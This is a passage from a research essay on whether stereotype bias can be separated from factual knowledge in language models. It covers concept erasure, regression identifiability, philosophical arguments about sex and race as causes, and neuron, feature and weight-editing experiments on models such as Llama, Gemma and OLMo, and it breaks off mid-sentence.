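This reasoning assumes that the edit changes only the target, which is often false. A reader also learns from "Mrs" that the person is married. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024), in *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, cite studies in which names typical of Black Americans led people to form beliefs about social class and criminal record as well as race. Two CVs that differ only in the name can therefore lead an employer to different beliefs about the applicants' race, social class and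 criminal record.

Asking a language model to write the pairs can make this worse. *Your Causal Variables Are Irreducibly Subjective*, a 2026 essay, describes a project called RATE, in which researchers used a model to rewrite texts with one attribute changed. This introduced systematic bias because the rewritten texts also differed from the originals in other ways. The researchers corrected for this by rewriting each text twice, so they could compare two rewritten texts.

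Minimal pairs also require a suitable edit to exist. To change the gender that people associate with "nurse", you have to replace the word, for example with "plumber", and a plumber also differs from a nurse in workplace, training and much else. Averaging over many occupations helps if these differences cancel out, but not if they vary with the target, as sentiment can vary with topic in a set of reviews.

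### Two correlated causes

When no pair is clean, researchers can use regression to estimate the effects of two causes from many cases. Suppose that for each of $n$ occupations a researcher records how strongly people associate the job with women ($t$), how often writers use "she" for it ($k$), and the model's share of "she" ($y$). Rescale $t$ and $k$ to have mean 0 and variance 1, and suppose that

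$$y = \beta_t t + \beta_k k + \epsilon$$

where $\epsilon$ is everything else that affects the share, with variance $\sigma^2$. The coefficient $\beta_t$ is the effect of the stereotype when usage is held fixed.

Let $r$ be the correlation between $t$ and $k$. The best linear prediction of $t$ from $k$ is $rk$, so the part of the stereotype that varies independently of usage is $t - rk$. Its variance is

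$$1 - 2r^2 + r^2 = 1 - r^2$$

Regression can learn about $\beta_t$ only from this part, which gives

$$\text{Var}(\hat\beta_t) = \frac{\sigma^2}{n(1-r^2)}$$

With uncorrelated causes the variance would be $\sigma^2/n$, so the correlation multiplies it by $1/(1-r^2)$.

| Correlation | Variance multiplied by | Occupations needed to match 200 uncorrelated ones |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 200 |
| 0.6 | 1.6 | about 310 |
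| 0.95 | 10 | about 2,050 |
| 0.99 | 50 | about 10,050 |
| 1 | no limit | no number is enough |

At any correlation below 1, the question has an answer and more data bring the researcher closer to it, although a sample of 10,050 occupations may be impractical to collect. At exactly 1, $t$ and $k$ are equal in every case, and the equation becomes $y = (\beta_t + \beta_k)t + \epsilon$. The data then determine only the sum of the two effects. If the sum is 0.2, the stereotype could have an effect of 0.2 and usage none, or the reverse, or the effects could be 5 and −4.8.

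A simpler example shows which data help. Suppose $t$ and $k$ can each be only +1 or −1, equally often, and that they agree in 990 cases and disagree in 10. The correlation is 0.98, and the variance of the estimated effect works out as

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{4}\left(\frac{1}{990} + \frac{1}{10}\right) \approx 0.025\,\sigma^2$$

Adding ten cases in which the causes disagree would almost halve the uncertainty in the estimate, whereas adding a thousand in which they agree would reduce it by only about half a per cent. If the data contain no cases of disagreement, no estimate is possible until some are added.

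The derivation assumes that the researcher measures both causes without error. Suppose instead that $t$ and $k$ are the same thing, measured once with a survey and once by counting words. Errors in the two measurements will push their correlation below 1, and the regression will then estimate a separate effect for each, with the larger effect for the more accurate measurement. The researcher can therefore get two precise-looking estimates even though there is only one cause.

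### Erasing a concept from a model

Researchers can also try to create the missing case inside the network by removing a concept from the activations and seeing how the model behaves without it. This is called concept erasure. *LEACE* (2023), short for least-squares concept erasure, gives an exact method for removing whatever a linear classifier could use to detect the concept.

The aim is that no linear classifier can predict the concept from the activations better than it could by ignoring them. *LEACE* proves that this holds exactly when the average activation is the same for every class. For example, if the classes are biographies of women and biographies of men, a linear classifier's average output for each group depends only on that group's average activation. If those averages are equal, its average output is the same for both groups. Equal averages are also equivalent to zero covariance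 between the concept and every component of the activations.

The method has three steps:

1. Rescale and rotate the activations so that every direction has a variance of 1 and no two directions are correlated. Statisticians call this whitening.
2. Find the directions that covary with the concept, and remove them.
3. Reverse the whitening, so that the rest of the activations return to their original scale.

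In one formula,

$$r(x) = x - W^{+} P\, W\,(x - E[x])$$

where $W$ whitens the activations, $P$ keeps only the directions that covary with the concept, and $W^{+}$ reverses the whitening. Of all the linear edits that achieve the aim, this one moves the activations the least, measured by average squared distance.

A small example shows the benefit of the whitening. Let the concept $z$ be +1 or −1, let one activation $x_1$ be +1 or −1 independently of $z$, and let a second activation be $x_2 = x_1 + z$. Setting $x_2$ to zero removes the concept, with an average squared change of 2. LEACE also removes the concept, but it replaces $x_2$ with $x_1$, which halves the change because it keeps the part of $x_2$ that is independent of $z$.

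Even the smallest edit that erases a concept also removes legitimate information correlated with it. Suppose the activations hold the stereotype $t$ and the usage $k$ from the regression, and we erase $t$. LEACE sets $t$ to zero and turns $k$ into $k - rt$, which has a variance of $1 - r^2$. At a correlation of 0.6, 64% of the variance in usage remains. At 0.95, less than 10% remains, and at 1, none does. The quantity $1 - r^2$ also limited the regression, because both depend on how much of one variable is independent of the other.

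This is a best case. If the activations held usage but not the stereotype, even a weak correlation between the two would make LEACE erase usage completely. So when a model predicts worse after an erasure, the reason may be that it lost legitimate information.

In practice, erasing a concept can seem to remove little else. *LEACE* reports a test on BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, using short biographies labelled with gender and profession. After erasure, linear classifiers could predict gender only at chance level, while accuracy at predicting profession fell from 79.3% to 77.3%. The typical gap between how often the classifier correctly identified women's and men's professions fell from 0.198 to 0.084. But when the researchers refitted the classifier to the erased activations, the gap rose to 0.158, probably because LEACE equalises the average activations for women and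 men over all the biographies, which doesn't make them equal among nurses or among surgeons.

He, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that some conflict of this kind is unavoidable. Their medical example uses 19,237 chest X-rays. The legitimate task is to detect a collapsed lung, and the concept to erase is the presence of a chest tube, which doctors use to treat the condition. About 88% of the X-rays with a tube show a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without.

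Suppose a linear score for collapsed lungs averages $m$ when the lung is healthy and $m + d$ when it has collapsed, with or without a tube. Then it averages $m + 0.88d$ over the X-rays with a tube and $m + 0.11d$ over the others, a difference of $0.77d$. Erasure requires these averages to be equal. So either $d$ is zero and the score no longer detects collapsed lungs, or the score must depend on the tube, for instance by being $0.77d$ lower when a tube is present. In the experiments, classifiers could still detect the tubes among patients with the same diagnosis.

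He and colleagues propose removing only the differences within each diagnosis. This recovers most of the accuracy that linear classifiers lost, but anyone who can predict the diagnosis can still guess that a patient probably has a tube. Whether that guess is acceptable depends on the norm, so the method can't be chosen on technical grounds alone.

LEACE also guarantees only that linear classifiers can't recover the concept, so a network may still recover it in some other way. When erasure does change a model's behaviour, the change can overstate how much the model relies on the concept. Using LEACE to erase part-of-speech information from every layer of Meta's LLaMA 7B raised its prediction error from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text. An older erasure method raised it to 3.24, so using only that method would have greatly overestimated the model's reliance on parts of speech. Removing random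 directions had no measurable effect, but this control doesn't rule out that LEACE also removed useful information correlated with parts of speech.

### Can sex or race change while all else stays fixed?

A stereotype and a usage rate are different things, even if they correlate closely. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020) argue in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* that sex is not separate in this way from the features we usually hold fixed when we study its effects. They use the example of comparing men and women within each department at Berkeley.

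That comparison assumes modularity, which means that we could alter one causal path and leave the others unchanged. For instance, men and women could choose departments at the same rates while sex kept its present meaning and its direct effect on admissions. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann think this misunderstands what sex is as a social category. More men than women apply to study maths, and people think of maths as a male subject. In their view, these facts are part of what being a man or a woman amounts to in our society, not just results of the category.

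They explain the idea with religion. Attending Mass and accepting the authority of the Pope are part of what makes Catholicism the religion it is, not effects of being Catholic in the way that a broken window is an effect of a thrown rock. An individual Catholic can skip Mass, but if every Catholic went to synagogue on Saturdays instead, it would be odd to insist that "Catholic" still meant the same thing and ask about its effect on, say, getting a job.

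An example gives a reason to think that sex is like this. Suppose an admissions officer rejects people with attached earlobes because a childhood bully had them. This is unfair, but it isn't the kind of discrimination that worries us about sex, because earlobes make no difference to how people live. In a society that steered people with attached earlobes away from maths from childhood, rejecting them would be a much more serious wrong. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann conclude that the social patterns are part of the category that anti-discrimination rules protect, so an analysis that removes them is no longer about that category.

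The earlobe example shows that social patterns affect how wrong it is to act on a trait, but it doesn't quite show that they are part of the trait. A crowd makes it dangerous to shout "fire" in a theatre, but the crowd is not part of the shout. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann also leave open how to tell which features constitute a category and which are its effects. Sex would plausibly mean something different if all the patterns in education and work disappeared, but much less plausibly if two departments had a different mix of applicants.

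Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's argument also does not depend on a perfect correlation between sex and choice of department. Some women applied to Berkeley's department A and many men applied to department F, so an analyst has plenty of applicants who did not choose the department usual for their sex. The regression produces an estimate, but Hu and Kohler-Hausmann dispute whether it measures the effect of sex, and data on more applicants would not settle that.

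### Changing a signal instead

One reply is to study something that researchers can change. Greiner and Rubin (2011), in *Causal Effects of Perceived Immutable Characteristics*, propose that studies of discrimination should examine the effect of perceiving someone's race or sex rather than the effect of the trait itself. Researchers can change the name on a CV, but they can't change an applicant's race while keeping everything else the same. *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Status of Race* lists this as one of three main responses to the problem. Another response treats race as a cluster concept.

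The change of focus also helps researchers decide what to hold fixed. Greiner's *Timing Is Everything* explains that the natural starting point is the moment when the decision-maker first perceives the trait. Researchers can hold constant anything settled before then, such as the applicant's exam results. Later events, such as how warmly the interviewer behaves, may result from the perception, so adjusting for them could hide part of the effect.

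The approach suits language models well. A model like GPT-2 processes text from left to right, so when a researcher changes "Mr Patel" to "Mrs Patel", all the activations before the title stay the same. The researcher knows where the difference enters and can repeat the test thousands of times. They can then answer the clear question of whether the model's output changes when only the title changes.

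But it leaves open what the signal conveys and whether responding to it is wrong. In their 2024 paper, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann describe a prosecutor deciding whether to bring charges. Suppose that when she takes a suspect to be Black, she also assumes that he is poor. If that assumption is part of perceiving his race, a study of the full effect should let it vary. A researcher who puts the same income in every file removes some of the effect. They may have a good reason, such as thinking that acting on assumed poverty is not racial discrimination, but they have then applied a norm and should say so.

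We also can't learn what happened before the decision by studying perceptions. An experiment that varies the names on applications could show whether Berkeley's departments treated similar candidates alike, but not why so many women applied to department F.

The reply helps less with the nurse sentence, which has no name to change. Replacing "nurse" with "plumber" would only confirm that the occupation affects the pronoun, which both researchers already accept.

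### When the data don't pick out the variables

In all these examples, a person chose the variables. Researchers have also tried to have an algorithm find them. This is called disentanglement, which means learning a representation in which each number tracks one underlying factor of the data, such as the size or brightness of an object in a picture. The learning is unsupervised if nobody labels the factors.

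Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, prove that this is impossible without further assumptions. Suppose size and brightness are independent, and rescale each to follow the same bell curve, with mean 0 and variance 1. Call them $z_1$ and $z_2$, and define two new factors:

$$u = \frac{z_1 + z_2}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad v = \frac{z_1 - z_2}{\sqrt{2}}$$

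$u$ and $v$ also follow the bell curve and are independent of each other. A program could draw exactly the same pictures from $u$ and $v$ by converting them into size and brightness. But a change in size alone changes both $u$ and $v$. A representation that separates size from brightness therefore mixes up $u$ and $v$, and vice versa. We can't tell from the pictures which pair is right.

The theorem extends this to any number of independent factors above one and to any distribution with a density. There are always infinitely many ways to mix the factors completely without changing the distribution of the data. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) stresses that unlimited data would not help.

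Disentanglement may still work in practice if real data has structure that favours one set of factors and the algorithm makes the right assumption about that structure. Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven sets of images. The random starting point and the settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method, and they found no reliable way to pick out the good models without labels.

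Sparse autoencoders are also unsupervised, but they add the assumption that only a few features are active at a time. This can rule out mixtures such as $u$ and $v$, because a mixture of two rarely active features is active more often than either of them. Finding the right features depends on whether the network really uses only a few at a time. If it does, and other features fit the activations equally well, the choice between them is underdetermined, and labels or experiments on the network could settle it.

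*Your Causal Variables Are Irreducibly Subjective* argues, more radically, that defining the variables comes before any causal analysis and that no formal method can do it for us. One of its examples, from the epidemiologist Miguel Hernán, is that you can't sensibly ask whether obesity causes death until you say how someone's weight would change, since diet, surgery and illness affect health differently. Similarly, a researcher who says that an attention head makes a model truthful has to say what counts as truthful. The essay recommends describing each variable in plain language, having a language model label texts accordingly, checking the labels by hand and publishing the whole procedure.

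This is sensible advice, but "subjective" is too strong. Researchers choose which variable to study, but once it is defined, the effect of intervening on it doesn't depend on their judgment. Some choices are also better than others, for example because they predict how a model will behave in new situations. Publishing the labels makes a definition of bias easy to reproduce and criticise, but it can't show that the definition separates bias from knowledge.

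### The sample, the world and the concept

When two things always occur together, the reason may lie in the sample, in the world or in the concept.

| Source | Why no case separates them | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| The sample | such cases exist, but the researcher has none | collecting some |
| The world | the definitions allow such a case, but none occurs | building one, if possible |
| The concept | the definitions rule it out | changing a definition |

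The problem is easiest to fix when it comes from the sample. If a list contains only nurses, librarians, plumbers and engineers, the gender people associate with each occupation may always match the gender of most of its workers. The researcher can separate the two by adding occupations that people picture as male although most of the workers are women.

Physics has an example of the second kind. An object's inertial mass determines how hard it is to accelerate, and its gravitational mass determines how strongly gravity pulls on it. Physicists have never found an object for which the two differ, but they keep testing because they know what a difference would look like. Unlike physicists, researchers who study language models can often create a case where two properties differ. For example, they could train a small model on invented text in which a made-up occupation is nearly always followed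 by "she", even though the text says that most people who do the job are men.

If "bias" and "knowledge of usage" name the same tendency, no invented text can separate them. It isn't always obvious whether two things are inseparable because of facts about the world or because of the concept itself. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann think that the social patterns associated with sex partly define the category, while their opponents think that sex and those patterns happen to go together. If Quine was right, there may be no sharp line between these positions.

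If someone calls the nurse completion biased, a researcher can ask them to describe a model with the same knowledge but no bias. One possible answer is a model that writes "she" nine times in ten when it continues a novel, but "they" when it drafts a letter about a nurse it knows nothing about. That model could exist, so under this definition a model can have the knowledge without the bias, and an experiment could test whether a given model has the bias too.

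## Experiments on separating bias from knowledge in language models

Several teams have labelled a stereotype and a related piece of knowledge in advance, then tried to remove the stereotype from a language model without losing the knowledge. Some models lost very little knowledge and others lost a lot, partly because the teams chose different knowledge to protect.

### "The nurse is nice, isn't"

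Veloso and Schütze built the GKnow benchmark to compare stereotyped gender with factual gender. For example, "The nurse is nice, isn't" tests the stereotype and "The sister is nice, isn't" tests factual gender. Other prompts use a name or a pronoun, or ask the model to state the person's gender. The stereotyped subjects are 40 occupations and about 60 adjectives, such as "nurturing". The benchmark has 91,490 prompts, and the experiments used 6,992 of them.

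They first looked for the circuit the model uses for each kind of prompt. They ran the model on a prompt and on a version with the gender reversed, estimated how much each connection contributed to the difference in the answer, and kept the highest-scoring connections. To test whether a circuit also works for other kinds of prompts, they ran it on those prompts and measured its faithfulness, the share of the full model's performance that it recovers. In Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, the circuit for stating the gender of a stereotyped subject recovered all of the performance (a faithfulness of 1.0) on prompts where a pronoun gives the gender. Circuits for nouns such as "sister" also did well on stereotyped prompts. Circuits for names transferred least to other tasks.

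Some of this overlap may come from the method. To find the circuit for "nurse", the search compares the original prompt with one that replaces "nurse" with a plainly male word. A connection scores highly if its value differs between the two prompts and the difference affects the answer. The circuit for the stereotype can therefore include connections that carry the meaning of the male word. A search that compared "nurse" with "plumber" would avoid this problem.

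### Ablating fifty neurons

The ablation experiment doesn't depend on the circuits. Veloso and Schütze ranked Llama's neurons by their contribution to stereotyped answers and set the top 50 to zero. The table gives the average probabilities of the expected answer, the opposite-gender answer and a neutral answer ("they" or "person"), as shares of their total.

| Prompts | Neurons ablated | Expected | Opposite | Neutral |
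|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stereotyped | none | 67.7% | 28.9% | 3.4% |
| Stereotyped | 50 | 47.0% | 23.8% | 29.2% |
| Factual | none | 91.5% | 7.2% | 1.3% |
| Factual | 50 | 79.9% | 12.4% | 7.8% |

The ablation made the model less accurate on factual gender. Before it, the model preferred the right answer on every factual prompt, and afterwards it preferred a wrong one on about a tenth of them. Ablating 50 random neurons changed almost nothing, so the damage is specific to these neurons.

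Whether the ablation looks selective depends on the scale. It looks partly selective in terms of probability, since the probability of the expected answer fell by about 21 percentage points on stereotyped prompts and 12 on factual ones. But neurons add to the scores from which the model computes its probabilities, and the same change in a score moves a probability near 100% less than one near 50%. Odds account for this. The odds of the expected answer fell by a factor of about 2.4 on stereotyped prompts (from 2.1 to 0.9) and about 2.7 on factual ones (from 10.8 to 4.0), so by this measure the ablation harmed the knowledge slightly more than the stereotype. The odds are approximate because they come from averages over many prompts.

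How much the ablation reduced bias also depends on what counts as unbiased. If an unbiased model is one that gives "she" and "he" equal probability, the ablation hardly helped, because on stereotyped prompts the expected gender went from 2.3 to 2.0 times as likely as the opposite one. On factual prompts, the same ratio fell from 12.8 to 6.5. The ablation achieved much more if an unbiased model is one that outputs "they" when the gender is unknown, since the neutral share on stereotyped prompts rose from 3% to 29%.

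Veloso and Schütze tested whether a better choice of neurons could remove only the stereotype. They ablated 50 neurons that ranked highly for stereotyped prompts but not for the others. The expected answer's share on stereotyped prompts stayed at about 68%, and the model's preferred answers didn't change. The stereotype apparently depended on neurons that also ranked highly for the other prompts.

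The size of the damage varied with the model and the type of ablation. Setting the 50 neurons in Llama to their average values instead of zero lowered the expected answer by only 6 points on stereotyped prompts and 3 on factual ones. In OLMo-7B, an open model trained mainly on English, the same procedure lowered it by 14 points on stereotyped prompts (from 63.7% to 49.8%) and 33 on factual ones (from 90.1% to 57.5%). The damage could also extend beyond gender. Setting just five neurons in OLMo to zero made personal pronouns appear less than half as often among the model's ten most likely next words, and verbs more often.

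Someone who tested only the stereotyped prompts would have reported success. Veloso and Schütze therefore recommend testing factual gender whenever anyone claims to have removed gender bias.

### Names and professions

Shan and Mueller (2025), in *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, obtained a more encouraging result with sparse autoencoder features in Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google. They gave the model lists of eight words and asked it to label each one. In two tasks, the model labelled names by race or gender. In the other three, it labelled professions by race, gender or level of education. They counted labelling names as legitimate and labelling professions by race or gender as stereotyping.

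They chose 100 features per layer in two main ways. Attribution picks the features that contribute most to the probability of the answer. Correlation picks those whose activity goes up and down with a demographic label. After ablating the features, they measured accuracy on names and the KL divergence between the model's labels for professions and a reference distribution. For race and gender the reference was uniform, so an unbiased model would label a nurse "male" half the time. For education the reference came from US labour statistics.

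| Features ablated | Accuracy on names | Divergence for professions |
|---|---|---|
| Gender features (attribution) | 87.3% to 88.0% | 0.686 to 0.644 |
| Race features (attribution) | 94.9% to 92.9% | 0.910 to 0.599 |
| Education features (attribution) | not tested | 1.692 to 2.969 |
| Education features (correlation) | not tested | 1.692 to 1.172 |

The race result is the best evidence here that bias can be separated from knowledge, because divergence fell by a third while accuracy fell by only two points. The gender result is much smaller than it may seem, since a profession with a divergence of 0.644 from an even split still gets the same gender at least 93% of the time. Most professions didn't change, and the improvement came from a few such as cook and chief executive.

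Some evidence also suggests that the features do more than produce stereotypes. Those with the highest attribution respond to text such as dates, technical terms and programming syntax. Shan and Mueller suggest that the model uses formal language as a stand-in for competence and links competence with particular groups. A simpler possibility is that the features help the model follow the task's format. Ablating features chosen by attribution raised the output's perplexity, a measure of how irregular the text is, by 30% on average, but by only 3.4% for the race features in the table. When the prompt asked for the label before the word instead of after it, every race ablation increased racial bias and reduced accuracy on names.

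A test with right answers avoids the need to choose a reference distribution. In Winogender, the model has to work out whom a pronoun refers to. On the 240 items where the answer goes against the stereotype, ablating gender features chosen by attribution raised accuracy from 69.6% to 79.6%, and accuracy over all 720 items also rose. This is good evidence that the model relied less on the stereotype. It is weaker evidence about which features are responsible, because the other ways of choosing features worked nearly as well, including some that had slightly increased the divergence for professions.

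For education, the two methods gave opposite results. Ablating the features chosen by attribution caused what Shan and Mueller call "prior collapse", in which the model defaults to the most common label. Its labels for teachers went from 75% bachelor's and 25% master's degrees to all bachelor's, and most of its labels for counsellors changed from master's to bachelor's degrees. Ablating the features chosen by correlation spread the labels out and brought them closer to the labour statistics.

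### Protecting factual gender

Both of those experiments removed something and then checked what else was lost. Limisiewicz, Mareček and Musil (2025), in *Dual Debiasing*, instead designed their method, 2DAMA, to preserve factual gender while removing stereotypes. They used 219 professions that people associate with one gender and 13 pairs such as "king" and "queen" to work out which directions in the model's activations carry the stereotype and which carry factual gender. They then edited the model's weights to erase the stereotype directions, except for the few in which factual gender was much stronger.

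To measure the effect, they fitted a regression to the model's pronouns after professions they had held out:

$$p(\text{he}) - p(\text{she}) = a_s x_s + a_f x_f + b$$

Here $x_s$ and $x_f$ are people's ratings of how strongly a word suggests a man or a woman, with $x_s$ based on stereotype and $x_f$ on the word's meaning. A smaller $a_s$ means the stereotype has less influence, and a larger $a_f$ means the model relies more on the word's meaning. The results are for Llama 2 13B after edits to 12 of its layers.

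| Version of the model | Stereotype ($a_s$) | Factual gender ($a_f$) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.244 | 0.322 |
| Stereotype erased without protection | 0.098 | 0.159 |
| Stereotype erased, factual gender protected | 0.119 | 0.206 |

The protected version cut the influence of the stereotype by 51% and that of factual gender by 36%. Without protection, the cuts were 60% and 51%. Protection helped, but it still removed over a third of the effect the researchers wanted to keep. In the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, the protected method was barely selective, cutting the two influences by 45% and 40%. General ability hardly changed, and accuracy on a set of science questions fell by only one or two points.

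Limisiewicz and colleagues also prove that erasing the stereotype would leave factual gender intact if the two signals were conditionally independent and lay in perpendicular directions. They call the independence assumption "strong and unlikely to hold". In the edited layers, the method removed about 99% of the stereotype's covariance with the activations, but also 54% to 69% of the covariance with factual gender. Half of the stereotype's influence on the pronouns still remained, so it must also reach the output by other routes, perhaps through layers they didn't edit or signals that a linear method can't remove.

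When a model loses information about factual gender, it can develop a new bias. In a model adapted for translation, erasing the stereotype without protecting factual gender widened the gap between masculine and feminine nouns in Czech translation from 2.1 to 17.7 points. With the strongest protection tested, the gap was 7.2 points.

### A task that may be too easy

An earlier experiment separated gender from knowledge almost completely. In 2024 Samuel Marks and colleagues introduced SHIFT, in which a person inspects the sparse autoencoder features that a classifier relies on and ablates those that are irrelevant to the task. They tested it on a classifier trained to tell nurses from professors using short biographies from the Bias in Bios dataset. In the training data, every nurse was a woman and every professor was a man. The classifier was 63% accurate on a balanced test set, compared with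 93% for one trained on balanced data. After the researchers ablated 55 features and trained the first classifier further, its accuracy rose to 93%.

Gender and profession were perfectly correlated in the training data, so no regression on those labels could have separated them. SHIFT succeeded because a person added the missing information by judging that a feature for the word "she" should not be used to decide whether someone is a nurse.

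Critics replied that the task was too simple to validate the method. These biographies indicate gender largely through obvious words such as pronouns and titles. When the critics deleted those words and trained a classifier on the remaining text, it reached 93.7% accuracy without an autoencoder. They also found that most of the method's effect came from 10 features at the very start of the network, where a feature can do little more than detect particular words. Ablating only these 10 gave 85.6% accuracy before further training, compared with 88.5% for ablating all 55.

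The critics want researchers to try SHIFT on concepts that are harder to tell apart. For example, a model that scores answers might be rewarding correctness or flattery. No list of words would separate those two, so success would be more informative. The critics don't conclude that SHIFT is a bad method.

### Side effects of steering

Steering a model's features can also affect abilities that the steering does not target. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (October 2024) reported tests of 29 features from Claude 3 Sonnet at strengths from −20 to 20. Steering between −5 and 5 did little harm to the model's scores on general knowledge and medical questions, but scores dropped sharply outside that range.

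Even within the safe range, a feature's label was a poor guide to its effects. Turning up a feature for awareness of gender bias from −5 to 5 raised the BBQ score for gender bias by 10% and for age bias by 13%. A feature for anti-abortion views had a larger effect on answers about immigration (about 22%) than a feature for concerns about immigration (about 4%). Anthropic points out that the text that activates a feature may not match the feature's effect on the output.

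Turning up a feature for neutrality and impartiality reduced bias scores in all nine of BBQ's categories, although it may have slightly lowered accuracy. A second feature, for presenting multiple perspectives, had a similar effect without the loss of accuracy. The results are promising, but BBQ gives models credit for answering that there isn't enough information, so a feature that made the model more cautious would also lower its bias score. The general knowledge tests wouldn't detect this added caution. A benchmark that includes real differences between groups might, since Wang and colleagues found that asking models to be unbiased made them worse at recognising such differences. The study also estimated each answer from only 10 samples. In a small comparison, it found that prompting had side effects similar to those of steering.

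Newer models show the same unpredictability. Tumurchuluun, Al Ghussin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Stereotypes from Representation to Output in Multilingual LLMs*, ablated features one at a time in three open models, using four sets of autoencoders. They had chosen features that responded differently to stereotyped and non-stereotyped answers, yet ablating one could lower or raise bias. For disability, ablation raised bias by an average of 0.280 with one set of autoencoders and lowered it by an average of 0.090 with another.

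No feature had an effect that was stable across social categories such as age and gender. This is partly because the criterion was strict, and a small, noisily measured effect would also fail it. In the set with the strongest effects, 9.6% of the tests showed a statistically significant reduction in bias. In the other three sets, 1.8% to 4.3% did, and chance alone would produce about 2.5% if the threshold was the usual 5%. Tumurchuluun and colleagues mainly measured changes in bias, so their results don't show how much legitimate knowledge the ablations removed.

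### Why the results differ

The experiments set out to remove and keep different things.

| Experiment | Meant to remove | Meant to keep | What the researchers changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veloso and Schütze | gender guessed from a job or trait | gender from word meanings, names and pronouns | neurons |
| Shan and Mueller | race or gender guessed from a job | race or gender guessed from a name | sparse autoencoder features |
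| Limisiewicz and colleagues | gender guessed from a job | gender from word meanings | directions, by editing weights |
| SHIFT | gender as a clue to someone's job | other clues to the job | sparse autoencoder features |
| Anthropic | stereotyped answers | general and medical knowledge | strength of single features |

The kind of knowledge each study tested may explain much of the contrast between the first two rows. Shan and Mueller checked that the model could still label names, and in GKnow the circuits for names overlapped least in function with the rest. If Gemma is similar to Llama in this respect, name recognition was the knowledge most likely to survive. An ablation could leave name recognition intact and still damage the link between "woman" and "she", which Shan and Mueller didn't test in this way.

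They also checked only whether the model's label was right. When Veloso and Schütze set 50 of Llama's neurons to their average values, the right answer's share on factual prompts fell by 3 points, but its preferred answer changed on only about 1% of them. A count of right answers could miss a drop of that size.

The type of component matters as well. Suppose a model has two neurons, and that $s$ is the strength of the stereotype and $f$ the strength of factual gender:

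$$n_1 = s + f, \qquad n_2 = s - f$$

Setting either neuron to zero removes some of both signals. But the average of the two neurons is $s$, and subtracting it from each leaves $f$ and $-f$, which preserves factual gender. Two functions can therefore be entangled in a model's neurons and still be separable along other directions. Limisiewicz and colleagues looked for such directions and only partly succeeded, but they used different models from Veloso and Schütze, so we can't tell from the two sets of results how much the change of method helped.

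Further experiments could settle most of these points. A researcher could apply both the neuron and the feature ablations to one model, then test it on names, word meanings and stereotyped prompts. To make the comparison fair, they would adjust each ablation until it reduced the stereotype by the same amount, then compare the knowledge lost. Repeating the experiment on other models, and with both zeros and averages in the ablations, would show how much the results depend on those choices.

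No experiment on separating bias from knowledge would show which knowledge should be preserved. Veloso and Schütze acknowledge that assuming someone's gender from their name can itself be a problem. Shan and Mueller count it as a success when the model still assigns a race to a name after an ablation. Someone who thinks it is wrong to guess a person's race from their name would count the same result as a failure to remove bias.

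### What makes entanglement measurable

All these experiments depend on lists that people drew up beforehand, with "nurse" on the stereotyped list and "sister" on the factual one. Let $C$ be a set of components to ablate, $S(C)$ the resulting change on the stereotyped prompts, and $F(C)$ the change on the factual ones. The two functions are easy to separate if some $C$ makes $S(C)$ large but leaves $F(C)$ close to zero. They are entangled to the extent that every $C$ that changes one also changes the other.

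The question "Are stereotyped and factual gender entangled in Llama's neurons?" is therefore well-posed, and Veloso and Schütze's ablations are evidence about the answer. More evidence could change the answer, because they tested only a few sets of the model's hundreds of thousands of neurons, and a set that removes only the stereotype may still exist. The answer could also differ between models, as the results for OLMo suggest.

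Now suppose we want to know whether a stereotype about nurses is entangled with the knowledge that writers tend to use "she" for nurses. "The nurse said that" would have to go on both lists, and we would measure both the stereotype and the knowledge by the model's preference for "she". Then $S(C) = F(C)$ for every set of components in every possible network. We could work this out without running the model, because it follows from our failure to say how the stereotype and the knowledge differ. The apparent perfect entanglement is therefore a case of construct incoherence.

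Researchers could count "she" as a stereotype only in a letter about an unknown nurse, and as knowledge of usage in a novel. The two lists would then contain different prompts, and researchers could test whether any ablation changes the letters but not the novels.

### Education as a borderline case

Shan and Mueller describe a person's education as "sometimes relevant" to their profession, which makes associations between the two harder to sort into knowledge and stereotype. Physicians need a medical degree, so a model that links the two reflects a fact about the job. Many security guards have no degree, but a program that treats a particular guard as having none might be unfair to them. The study includes both professions among its 41 and uses the same score to measure both.

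That score takes its reference from labour statistics, so it also counts ignorance of the real figures as bias. The scores for race and gender count any departure from an even split. After prior collapse, the model gave nearly the same answer for teachers, counsellors and software developers. It had lost knowledge about these professions and distinguished less between them, but its bias score rose by 75%.

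The improvement with the other set of features is just as hard to interpret. According to an appendix, the model originally assigned every lawyer a doctorate, and after the ablation it assigned a bachelor's or master's degree in more than half of cases. The main text describes the opposite change. American lawyers normally hold a professional doctorate in law, so if the appendix is right, the model became less accurate about lawyers while its overall score improved.

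Researchers could label some associations between occupations and education as knowledge or stereotype. The link between physicians and medical degrees could count as knowledge, because the law requires the degree. A guess that a particular guard never went to university could count as a stereotype. Researchers could then test whether the two kinds are entangled, as Veloso and Schütze did for gender. The link between managers and degrees is harder to label. Many employers ask managers for a degree, although people can do the job without one. It is debatable whether a model that expects the degree has learned a fact about hiring or picked up a prejudice, and until someone decides, researchers can't label the link as either.

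Some tests avoid that decision. A researcher could write a CV for a security guard with a master's degree in chemistry and ask the model for the guard's highest qualification. The answer "high school" would be wrong whichever norm the researcher prefers.

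## Checking whether more data would narrow the answer

Even if a researcher has stated an estimand and a norm, and can describe a model in which the stereotype changes while the knowledge stays the same, their experiments may be unable to answer the question. The fourth check is to imagine unlimited data of the kind they already collect and ask whether only one answer would be left. If so, more of that data is worth collecting. If several answers would remain, the researcher needs a different kind of data, an extra assumption or a different question.

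### Identifiability

Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if unlimited data of a given kind would fix its value. Let $\theta$ stand for everything about the network that could affect the data, $P_\theta$ for the distribution of the data, and $q(\theta)$ for the estimand. Then $q$ is identifiable if, for every $\theta$ and $\theta'$ that the researcher's assumptions allow,

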